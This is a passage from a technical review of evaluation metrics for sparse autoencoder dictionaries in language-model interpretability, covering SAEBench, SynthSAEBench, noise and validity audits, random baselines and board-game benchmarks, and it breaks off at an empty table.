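Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, the researchers train a linear probe to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The probe learns to use gender as well as profession. They zero a small number of units related to gender, usually 20, and test the probe on biographies with every combination of gender and profession. The score is

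SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 65% to 85%, and a probe trained on unbiased data reaches 95%, the score is 20/30 = 0.67.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works with several classes, such as accountants, attorneys and dentists. Each class has its own probe. The researchers zero the units most relevant to one class and measure how much accuracy every probe loses:

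TPP = average loss for the targeted class − average loss for the other classes

If zeroing the accountant units lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and each other probe's accuracy by 2 points, the score for that class is 0.18.

Neither TPP nor SCR runs the rest of the network. Both measure how ablation affects a probe trained on the activations, and the network may not use the information that the probe reads. Researchers also use a probe to select the units, one for the targeted class in TPP and one for the unwanted signal in SCR. If a probe reads along direction w, zeroing a unit with activation h and decoder direction d changes its reading by −h(w · d). The selected units are those that contribute most to the probe, so ablating them will almost certainly damage it. The more informative results are how much of the probe's evidence a few units carry and how little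 ablating them affects the other probes.

This can still reveal a badly divided dictionary. Suppose one probe detects mammals by reading m, another detects pigs by reading p, and both are perfect on the ten toy inputs. Zeroing the faithful mammal unit lowers the mammal probe's accuracy to 20% and leaves the pig probe alone, a difference of 0.8. In the absorbed dictionary, zeroing A lowers the mammal probe only to 60%, because the pigs still contain m. Zeroing B as well lowers it to 20%, but also lowers the pig probe to 60%. The difference is 0.4 either way, so the test favours the faithful dictionary. (TPP itself uses classes that exclude one another, so this is only an analogy.)

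SCR and TPP therefore mostly support the first of the four claims. They also require that a concept be readable from a few units that other concepts don't share. Their reliability as benchmarks is a separate question for the discussion of evaluation suites.

### Separate when they fire, mixed when they act

Mueller and colleagues used generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area to test whether a unit that responds to a single concept can also be used to change that concept alone. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and varied how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in the training data.

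The concepts looked well separated when judged by correlation. Most units were informative about only one concept, and simple classifiers could predict every concept from the units. The main weakness was that each concept was spread over several units, and classifiers generally needed about ten units to reach their best accuracy.

The researchers then steered the unit most correlated with each concept and used a probe on the model's final layer to measure what changed. They scored each unit by

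selectivity = |change in its own concept| / sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|

A unit that shifts "positive sentiment" by 2 and unrelated values by a total of 4 has a selectivity of 0.5. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three SAE designs, the two models and two levels of correlation, so in every setting the unrelated changes added up to more than the intended one on average. However, that total covers many values. If there are about eight, a selectivity of 0.3 means that a typical unrelated change is around 40% as large as the intended one. That is a serious side effect, but the intended change would still usually be the largest.

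Steering two units at once had almost exactly the same effect as steering each separately and adding the results. The summed effects explained at least 98% of the variation in the measured ones, so the side effects don't seem to come from units interfering with each other. Unit B in the toy pair shows how a unit can have side effects without interference. Adding B and the car unit together gives exactly the sum of their separate effects, but B still adds both "mammal" and "pig" every time.

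The experiment is limited to four concepts in artificial sentences, at a steering strength far outside the normal range. Its final-layer probe may be a good guide to the output, but doesn't measure the output directly. The units most correlated with a concept may also be the wrong ones to steer. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work by Arad and colleagues, who found that the units that detect a concept in the input hardly overlap with those that control it in the output. Researchers also disagree about whether well-chosen units steer better than simpler methods, as the title of *Steering LLMs?* suggests.

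### One unit, different effects in different contexts

A unit's effect can also change from one prompt to another. Hoang and colleagues removed the same unit in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and recorded how all the output logits changed. Removing the unit always shifts the dictionary's output along the same decoder direction, but later layers process that shift together with everything else in the prompt.

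They first looked for units that support operations within a prompt, such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule. For each task, they selected units that were active on at least 90% of examples and zeroed them all together. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of words and the model has to give the right label. Zeroing nine TopK units lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while zeroing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average, so the damage didn't come simply from removing nine active units.

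They then measured how consistent each unit's effect was by averaging the cosine similarity between its effects in every pair of contexts. Of the 239 units selected across the tasks and dictionaries (counting a unit once for each task it appears in), only three had an effect whose direction stayed steady across contexts.

For these units, inconsistent effects don't necessarily mean that the label is wrong. A unit that helps the model copy an earlier word should affect "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its consistency could be near 0 even if it performs the same operation every time. The right label would describe that operation, which a test for a fixed effect on particular words would miss.

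Units related to facts might be expected to behave more steadily. Hoang and colleagues tested those that RAVEL had selected for the countries of cities, if they had at least eight measurable effects:

| Dictionary | Units tested | One steady direction | Other simple patterns, in a few directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30% |

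Only 25 of these 10,632 units (about 0.2%) pushed the output in one steady direction. More had effects that stayed within a few directions, but most showed no simple pattern.

These figures probably understate how many useful units have steady effects. RAVEL's masks select thousands of units, some of which may hardly matter, and the analysis included any effect larger than numerical zero. If a unit's effects are tiny, their directions may be mostly noise. The categories also depend on thresholds that Hoang and colleagues chose, and all the dictionaries came from one layer of one model. Still, the results mean that a steering effect found on one set of prompts may not carry over to another, even if the unit's label fits both.

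## How do evaluation suites combine the measures, and can their rankings be trusted?

No single measure covers everything that could make a dictionary good, so researchers usually compare designs on several. An evaluation suite packages the tests so that everyone runs them the same way. The standard suite for language-model dictionaries is SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released with more than 200 dictionaries and their scores.

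### Eight tests and what they disagree about

| Group | Test | Does Matryoshka lead at an L0 of 40 to 200? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | No |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | No |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Yes |
| Concept detection | Absorption | Yes |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Yes |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Yes |
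| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Yes |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | No |

Earlier sections describe all of these except unlearning, which tests whether a dictionary can help remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers find units that fire often on biology texts but seldom on Wikipedia articles, then set them to negative values whenever they fire. A dictionary scores well if the model then fails questions about hazardous biology but still answers general-knowledge questions correctly.

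Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 units), with L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. They used one layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Pythia-160M, and trained every dictionary on the same text in the same order. This makes the comparison much fairer than one between dictionaries published by different groups.

Matryoshka dictionaries led on five of the eight tests but ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction at L0 values below 100. Although the original ReLU design had the worst reconstruction, its widest dictionaries were the best at identifying a concept from a single unit when L0 exceeded 200.

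The five tests in "five of eight" are closely related, so the count is weaker evidence than a majority of independent tests would be. All five give a dictionary a higher score for keeping a concept in a few units of its own, and three belong to the same group. A suite with four reconstruction measures and two disentanglement tests would have produced a different count from the same dictionaries.

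Width also had mixed effects. In every design, wider dictionaries generally reconstructed better and scored higher on automated interpretability. Absorption also got worse with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries. SCR scores fell with width for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that general units split into narrower ones as a dictionary grows. They also considered a simpler explanation, that SCR zeroes a fixed number of units and so changes a smaller fraction of a wider dictionary, but the pattern remained when they varied that number.

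The best L0 depended on the test. Automated interpretability results were best at low values, and sparse probing and SCR results at intermediate ones. Reconstruction, absorption, RAVEL and TPP results were best at high values, above 400 for RAVEL and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, which is a sensible default for someone with no particular use in mind. Someone who wants to edit facts would probably choose a higher value.

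Rankings also changed with the language model. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and similar concepts only weakly.

### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the eight results into one number. Users care about different things, and the tests have different scales and amounts of noise, so any set of weights would be arbitrary.

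Even the choice of scale can change which dictionary ranks first. In the comparison by Bussmann and colleagues described earlier, the Matryoshka dictionary explained 70% of the variance with an absorption rate of 0.05, and the BatchTopK dictionary explained 72% with a rate of 0.49. If we score each dictionary by a weighted average of explained variance and 1 minus the absorption rate, Matryoshka ranks first unless reconstruction gets more than about 96% of the weight. If we first rescale each measure so that the worse dictionary gets 0 and the better one gets 1, BatchTopK ranks first as soon as reconstruction gets more than 50%.

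### Deriving the tests from a purpose

Zhang and Wang object that a list of metrics leaves "quality" undefined. They begin with what a dictionary is for, which they take to be explaining a network's behaviour in terms that people understand. They then imagine a fixed set of concepts worth naming, and ask how the units would have to match it:

- Every concept needs a unit, or some explanations will be incomplete.
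- Each concept should have only one unit, or its contribution will be divided among duplicates.
- Each unit should stand for one concept, or a reader cannot tell which concept was present.
- Every unit should stand for something, which rules out dead units.
- Few units should be active on one input, because nobody can read an explanation with a thousand terms, however clear each term is.

This gives a reason for each measurement and predicts conflicts between them. A dictionary with fewer units than there are concepts must omit or combine some concepts, while one with too many units must leave some idle or duplicate others. Zhang and Wang see this conflict in 246 SAEBench dictionaries, where better reconstruction tended to come with lower automated interpretability. The rank correlation was −0.66 overall and −0.88 at the smallest width. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the dictionaries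 in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. But differences in L0 may be a simpler explanation. Raising L0 improves reconstruction and tends to lower interpretability, and L0 varied widely among the dictionaries at each width.

Researchers can also use the framework to check what a test responds to. TPP and RAVEL should depend on whether units are distinct and stand for one concept each. But within groups of the same model and width, their scores mostly followed reconstruction, with rank correlations of 0.77 for TPP and 0.97 for RAVEL. Zhang and Wang point out that researchers cannot edit a concept that the dictionary did not capture. L0 probably contributes too, because high values favour all three scores. Still, RAVEL adds little information beyond reconstruction when the dictionaries differ widely in L0. It is more informative at a fixed L0, where Matryoshka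 leads on RAVEL but not on reconstruction.

For three other tests, Zhang and Wang combined the two criteria that each test should depend on and compared the result with the test's scores. The correlations were 0.46 for SCR, 0.26 for sparse probing and 0.25 for absorption. Zhang and Wang describe these links as verified, but a correlation of 0.26 accounts for less than 7% of the variation in ranks.

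The main difficulty is that the criteria can't be used to judge a dictionary until someone chooses the concepts. In the toy pair, if the concepts are "mammal", "pig" and "car", the faithful dictionary has a unit for each, but the absorbed one has no mammal unit. If they are "dog", "pig" and "car", only the absorbed dictionary has a unit for each. Zhang and Wang accept that the concept set has to be fixed at a stated level of detail, and that nobody can list it completely for a real language model.

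In practice they fall back on proxies, which don't settle the toy case either. The two dictionaries tie on reconstruction and dead units, the absorbed one is sparser, and the faithful one has fewer near-duplicates. Without weights for the criteria, there is still no way to choose between them, just as with a list of metrics. The criterion against dead units also seems to come more from the appeal of neat one-to-one matching than from the stated purpose, since a dead unit never appears in an explanation and so can't make one worse. The proposal is therefore more useful for deciding which tests belong in a suite than for ranking dictionaries.

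### A test bed with known features

Whether a suite's tests work is easiest to check on data whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* generates each artificial activation in four steps:

1. Choose which of 16,384 features are on. The most common is on in about 40% of inputs and the rarest in about 0.05%, with mild correlations between them.
2. Apply a hierarchy. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature can be on only if its parent is, and at most one sibling can be on at a time.
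3. Give each active feature a strength, which for a child rises and falls with its parent's.
4. Add up the feature directions, scaled by their strengths, and add a constant offset.

The trees contain thousands of feature pairs related in the way "mammal" and "pig" are, so the data is suitable for studying absorption. Because researchers know the true features, they can directly measure direction recovery and firing accuracy. Direction recovery is the average cosine similarity between units and true features after one-to-one matching. Firing accuracy is the average F1 score of the units as detectors of their best-matching features.

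None of the five designs tested came close to perfect. The best, Matryoshka, reached a firing accuracy of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the activations with the correct answers reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so a linear method could extract the information. Training a dictionary on this data takes only 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end processor, so researchers can repeat each run several times, which is seldom practical with a language model.

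### Does the same dictionary get the same score twice?

Chanin audited SAEBench using this test bed and two kinds of experiment on real language models. He examined six tests: sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and sae-probes. The last is a later addition that repeats sparse probing on 113 datasets instead of five. He left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning because it needs chat models.

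To measure noise, he ran each test five times on the same public dictionary of 65,000 units for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, so any difference between runs came from the test. The table gives the noise as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Test and setting | Mean score | Standard deviation | Noise | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 unit | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
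| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 unit | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 units | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 units | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 units | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

Noise in the settings Chanin highlights ranged from 0.2% to 23%, and it reached 39% for TPP with ten units. These percentages exaggerate some differences in noise. SCR with 500 units and TPP with 50 have almost the same standard deviation, but TPP's percentage is nearly four times as high because its average score is much lower.

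RAVEL's final score varies little between runs, partly because variations in its two components cancel out. The score averages the rate at which edits change the intended attribute and the rate at which they leave other attributes alone. These rates had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average had a standard deviation of only 0.001. In runs where the edits changed the intended attribute more often, they must also have disturbed other attributes more often, by almost the same amount.

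The last column answers a practical question: if two dictionaries each get one run, how far apart must their scores be before the gap is unlikely to be noise? If one score has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation √2 × s. With s known exactly, a 95% test would require a gap of 1.96 times that. Chanin estimated s from only five runs, which raises the multiplier to 2.78:

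smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

For sparse probing with one unit, s is 0.009, so the threshold is 3.93 × 0.009 ≈ 0.035. If one dictionary scores 0.72 and another 0.75, the gap of 0.03 could easily be noise. Averaging several runs lowers the threshold, which by Chanin's formula is about 2.3 s with three runs per dictionary and 1.5 s with five. (His text gives 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which do not follow from the formula.) The thresholds are approximate for other dictionaries, because the standard deviation varied up to about twofold across the four he tested.

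SAEBench was designed to be reproducible, and fixing the seed makes a test return the same number every time. But that number still depends on which seed was chosen, and another equally reasonable seed might have reversed a close ranking.

### Can the tests tell dictionaries apart?

Even a test with little noise can't help choose between dictionaries if it gives them all the same score. Chanin trained four deliberately different dictionaries, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with L0 values of 50 and 100, and scored them repeatedly during training on 1.5 billion tokens. For each test, he divided the spread between the dictionaries' average scores by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints. The ratio was 14 for squared error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 4 for sparse probing with one unit and 1.8 for automated interpretability. For RAVEL's two component rates it was 1.0 or less, so picking a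 winner from a single checkpoint would be close to guessing.

Some scores also got worse as training continued. TPP scores fell in all four dictionaries when the test zeroed 50 or more units, and SCR scores fell in both BatchTopK dictionaries even at the standard setting of ten units. Chanin treats this as clear evidence against the two tests, assuming that training improves a dictionary. That assumption is questionable because training improves reconstruction at a given sparsity, and in the toy example a sparsity penalty pushes a faithful dictionary towards the absorbed one. If a test detects absorption, its scores should fall as absorption grows. The declines are a good reason to suspect SCR and TPP, but the case against them also depends on the evidence from synthetic data.

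Researchers usually compare versions of one design, which is harder. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested groups each training step used, with three training seeds for each. He then split the variation in each score into the parts due to the variant, the training seed and the checkpoint. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 metric settings, a level that pure noise reached in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations.

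Four of the seven were basic statistics: the share of live units, squared error, explained variance, and the cosine similarity between original and rebuilt activations. The other three tested concept quality, using sae-probes with one unit, sae-probes with five units, and RAVEL's final score. For ordinary sparse probing with one unit, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%, so a researcher who trained each variant once would mostly be comparing seeds on this measure.

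In nine of the 34 settings, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner among the four variants. Chanin notes that picking winners at random would give this result 38% of the time, so nine settings is no more than chance would produce.

The tests' rankings agreed much less for the four similar dictionaries than for the four very different ones. The average rank correlation was 0.08 for the similar dictionaries and 0.44 for the different ones, counting only settings whose scores varied more between dictionaries than between checkpoints. For the similar dictionaries, sparse probing with one unit and with ten units gave partly opposite rankings, with a correlation of −0.4. However, a correlation over four items is crude, and tests of different properties need not agree.

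The four variants may also be about equally good at representing concepts. That would explain much of the suite's failure to separate them, since even a perfect test could not do so. The audit shows that most of the suite cannot guide a choice between these variants, but it does not show that one of them is better than the others.

### Do the scores follow true recovery?

For the remaining check, Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on the *SynthSAEBench* data, one for each combination of five designs and seven L0 values. Each had 4,096 units, enough to represent a quarter of the features in the data. He also built a perfect dictionary, whose units exactly match the directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features.

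He then made artificial versions of three tests. In sparse probing, the question "is this text in French?" becomes "is feature 1,347 on?" Some questions combine features, because a human concept such as "starts with L" may correspond to separate features for upper and lower case. In TPP, four sibling features from one family tree replace four professions. In SCR, the biased probe learns from data in which two unrelated features always occur together.

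The table gives the rank correlation between each test's scores and direction recovery across the 35 trained dictionaries. For sparse probing, "few units" means one and "many units" means 16. For the other tests, the terms mean ten and 500.

| Test | Few units | Many units |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.60 |
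| SCR | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, although it agreed less well with firing accuracy. Chanin explains that the probe can set its own threshold for each unit, so a unit that fires too often scores only slightly worse. He counts a test as valid if it agrees with either measure of recovery, which is a lenient standard.

TPP at its usual setting of ten units had no relation to direction recovery overall. It did correlate with recovery (0.42) for features outside the most common 4,096, even though these dictionaries had little room to represent them. Chanin suspects that TPP scores partly reflect how a dictionary mixes the features it covers with those it leaves out.

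SCR with ten units does fairly well in the table, but it ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. A researcher who kept raising a design's SCR score could therefore move it away from the correct answer. The perfect dictionary may rank low because it usually needs only one or two units to represent the unwanted feature. Zeroing ten would then remove several unrelated units as well, whereas a messier dictionary might need all ten. This problem should be worse with 500 units, and the correlation there was strongly negative.

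Chanin adds that SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed how often or how strongly the artificial features fired. Each altered version had only five trained dictionaries, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

Sparse probing has a different weakness. With 16 units, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every dictionary, while direction recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sixteen units together can identify a feature even if none of them points along it. A near-perfect probing score is therefore good evidence that an observer can read the concept from the units, but it does not show whether the dictionary matches the network's features fairly well or poorly.

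### Why a repeatable score can be invalid

Repeatability and validity are separate requirements. For example, a score that counted the units in a dictionary would never vary between runs and would distinguish any two dictionaries of different widths, but it would not measure whether the units match features.

In a more realistic example, Chanin took a public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each unit fired as before but wrote a direction belonging to another unit. The shuffled dictionary no longer correctly describes what the network represents. Yet the sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, while sae-probes stayed at 0.881 and automated interpretability at 0.790. All three tests depend only on when units fire, so they give repeatable scores but do not detect the damage.

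Scores did fall on the tests that change activations. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but the original score had a standard deviation of 0.029, so that drop is hard to distinguish from noise. SCR can therefore detect a gross fault, even though it ranks good dictionaries badly.

### What the synthetic data leave out

Chanin could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL against known features, because the artificial features have no meaning in words and there is no language model to run. The case for these two metrics is that their scores have low noise and improve during training.

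*SynthSAEBench* also assumes that every feature is a single direction. Its trees and correlations are much simpler than those of language, and its settings are educated guesses because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap. These guesses can affect how good a test appears to be. On the standard data, sparse probing for a single uncommon feature had a correlation of only 0.23 with direction recovery, which is appropriate because the dictionaries were not expected to represent such features. The correlation was 0.73 when features fired 1.5 times as often.

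Even so, SCR failed to rank a perfect dictionary correctly under simpler conditions, so there is little reason to expect it to do so in a real network. The artificial version of the test might, however, differ from the original in some way that matters.

### What a careful comparison should report

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, along with RAVEL's two component rates. Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka dictionaries lose two of the five tests on which they led. They still lead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, and they had the best firing accuracy of the five designs that *SynthSAEBench* compares. The claim that Matryoshka dictionaries keep concepts better separated is therefore reasonably well supported, but claims that one version of a design beats another by a point or two usually lack good support.

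To make such a claim convincing, researchers would need to train each version from several seeds, since the result of one run can be mostly luck, and score each dictionary more than once if the test is noisy. The paper should then report the gap alongside the variation between runs. Researchers should also test at several L0 values and include directly comparable baselines because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, many scores change with L0, and an apparent improvement may come from a difference in L0 alone. Researchers should choose the number of units in a probing or ablation test before seeing the results, or report every setting, because the winner can depend on that number.

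The choice of tests matters as much as the number of runs. Chanin suggests reporting reconstruction, sae-probes, sparse probing, RAVEL's final score and automated interpretability. Three of the five cannot detect shuffled decoder directions, and RAVEL ranks dictionaries with very different L0 values in nearly the same order as reconstruction does. None of the five measures absorption directly. A comparison meant to show which dictionary better matches the network's features should therefore add an absorption test and compare RAVEL scores at equal L0.

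## Would random units score as well?

A dictionary's score is evidence of learning only if a dictionary that had learned less would score lower. Researchers can test this with a random baseline, in which they replace something that training produced with random numbers and score the result in the same way. Comparing trained dictionaries with one another can't test it, because all their scores may come mostly from something other than learning.

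The test can show different things depending on what researchers randomise. If they randomise the network's weights and train an ordinary dictionary on its activations, they test whether the score depends on anything the network learned. Keeping the trained network and fixing part of the dictionary at random values tests whether the score depends on that part. A dictionary trained on a random network may describe that network accurately, so a high score there need not mean that the dictionary is bad.

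A clearly higher score for the trained dictionary is easy to interpret, but similar scores have several possible explanations. The metric may not respond to whatever the researchers randomised, the parts of the baseline that still learn may have compensated for the random ones, or the fully trained dictionary may have learned little more than the baseline.

### Freezing part of the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three restricted kinds:

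- With a frozen decoder, each unit writes along a fixed random direction, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
- With a frozen encoder, each unit reads along a fixed random direction, and only its threshold and decoder direction learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each unit's decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They trained these on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 units for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. L0 ranged from 80 to 320. The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match full training on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK dictionaries at Gemma's layer 12 and an L0 of 160 make clear:

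| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 unit | Sparse probing, 5 units | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder produced the 0.69 on sparse probing. The soft-frozen decoder produced the 0.73 on RAVEL and the automated interpretability score, which the detailed results list as 0.88. For JumpReLU dictionaries, explained variance was 0.85 with full training and 0.79 with the soft-frozen decoder, but only 0.58 with the frozen decoder and 0.60 with the frozen encoder.

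No single baseline matched full training on every metric. The frozen decoder came close on probing, but its RAVEL score of 0.55 is barely above the roughly 0.5 that a dictionary would get by changing nothing. The soft-frozen decoder matched full training on RAVEL but scored 0.06 lower on probing. Choosing the best baseline for each metric is a fair way to test whether that metric alone is enough to show learning, but it doesn't show that one mostly random dictionary can pass all the tests.

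"Match" is also a little strong. With three training seeds for each dictionary, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-unit probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Three seeds give little power to detect a difference, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality. Shi and colleagues add that trained and restricted dictionaries all had RAVEL scores close to 0.5 at the other two layers. Similar scores there are weak evidence that restricted dictionaries work as well, because the trained ones had little success.

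### How random is a frozen dictionary?

Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when units fire, as Chanin showed by shuffling the decoder directions. A dictionary with a frozen decoder can still learn when its units should fire. Freezing the encoder is therefore a better control for these two metrics, and the frozen-encoder dictionary did worse on both. Only about 30% of its units scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, whereas the fully trained dictionary averaged 0.90. Some of the frozen-encoder units still had clear themes, but most apparently did not.

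A soft-frozen unit that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, an angle of about 37 degrees, can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so nearly every feature is almost at right angles to nearly every starting direction. Training can therefore bring the unit to a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. By comparison, the fully trained dictionaries in Chanin's synthetic tests had average similarities of 0.56 to 0.79 with the true features.

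Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the allowed angle of any unit's starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen dictionary must work by combining nearly random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments". But the allowed angle is 37 degrees, which isn't vanishingly small. And although the calculation shows that no unit is likely to point exactly at a chosen feature, a unit can carry a lot of information about a feature without doing so.

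They also tried tighter limits. The table also includes a completely frozen decoder with the same kind of random start. For each limit, it gives the highest similarity the decoder can reach with a feature at right angles to its start.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Possible similarity to a feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 unit | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
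| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.95 lowered the RAVEL score by only 0.05, which supports the view that this test doesn't need accurate directions. Removing the last 18 degrees of movement lowered the score by another 0.12 and explained variance by 0.26. Even a little movement evidently improves both measures substantially, so it would be wrong to call the soft-frozen dictionary random.

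The frozen decoder in the earlier table took its directions from a random distribution with the same covariance as the network's activations, so they favoured the directions in which the activations vary most. Its explained variance was 0.57, compared with 0.43 when the directions were uniformly random.

When the probe could use five units, the gap between the trained dictionary and the best restricted baseline, as a share of the trained score, grew in five of the six combinations of layer and design. For JumpReLU at Gemma's layer 12, for example, it grew from 0.2% to about 6%. In the sixth combination, it shrank from 9.5% to 4.7%. Korznikov and colleagues call the five-unit gaps modest, but in the BatchTopK example above, the best baseline made about a third more errors than the trained dictionary (20% compared with 15%), a difference many users would care about.

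Results from early in training also suggest that ordinary dictionaries may get much of their reconstruction from small adjustments to random directions. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions were still close to their random starts. However, the directions could still move during the remaining 95% of training.

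Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They don't claim to have confirmed how the restricted dictionaries succeed, and they did not test transcoders. Their results show that a RAVEL score of 0.72 or an automated interpretability score of 0.88 doesn't require units that point accurately at features. The results don't establish whether fully trained units do point at features. Researchers could investigate this by training the restricted dictionaries on synthetic data, where they could measure how much of each feature the dictionaries recover.

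### Dictionaries for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained ordinary TopK dictionaries on several versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before any training
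- the trained model with random weights in place of its own, matched to the mean and variance of each original weight table, either with or without replacing the token embeddings
- a noise control, in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random embedding

The noise control scored near chance on automated interpretability, as expected, because the model receives a different input each time the same word appears. The random models scored higher, and at the largest size their scores overlapped with those of the trained model. The gap between random and trained models was wider at small sizes, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that automated scores separated trained from random one-layer networks. The random and trained models were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise control.

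Random networks can produce interpretable units because they preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose an input is a sum of features, x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, and a layer multiplies it by a random table of weights R. The result is

x₁(Rw₁) + x₂(Rw₂) + …

The features' directions have changed but their strengths have not, so sparse features are still sparse. Each token appears at only a small fraction of positions, and a random network with fixed embeddings still gives it a consistent direction. A dictionary can therefore find a unit for the word "trainers", and a language model can easily predict when it fires. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with a ReLU make activations easier to describe sparsely than their inputs, but they leave open which effect matters more in real models.

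The kinds of units did differ between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero for a unit that fires on only one token. It rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random models, where most units responded to one or a few tokens.

High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, since the noise control had the highest entropy. High entropy combined with a high automated score is more informative. In the random models, the more tokens a unit responded to, the worse its description usually predicted its firing. Only the trained model had units that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. An average over all units hides this difference, so it would help to report automated scores for single-token units separately from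 the rest.

The finding means that a high average automated interpretability score can come from the text and the network's architecture, so it can't by itself show that a dictionary has found something the network learned. The individual scores can still be accurate, since a unit for "trainers" really does fire on "trainers". Other metrics can be even more misleading. Shi and colleagues note that in SAEBench's comparison, targeted probe perturbation gave a higher score to a random network than to a trained one, though the random network's probes were much less accurate to begin with.

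### Board games with known positions

Dictionaries for random networks do badly on tests that require information a single token doesn't reveal. An early example is *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), which used models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The chess model received only lists of moves, yet it predicted legal moves 99.8% of the time, which requires keeping track of where the pieces are.

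This gives researchers a list of properties to look for, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of them, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. The study measures two things:

1. Coverage takes the best F1 score that any single unit achieves for each property, and averages these over all properties.
2. Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find every unit that indicates a property with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 new games, it predicts the property whenever any of those units fires, and calculates the F1 score of the predicted board.

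| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
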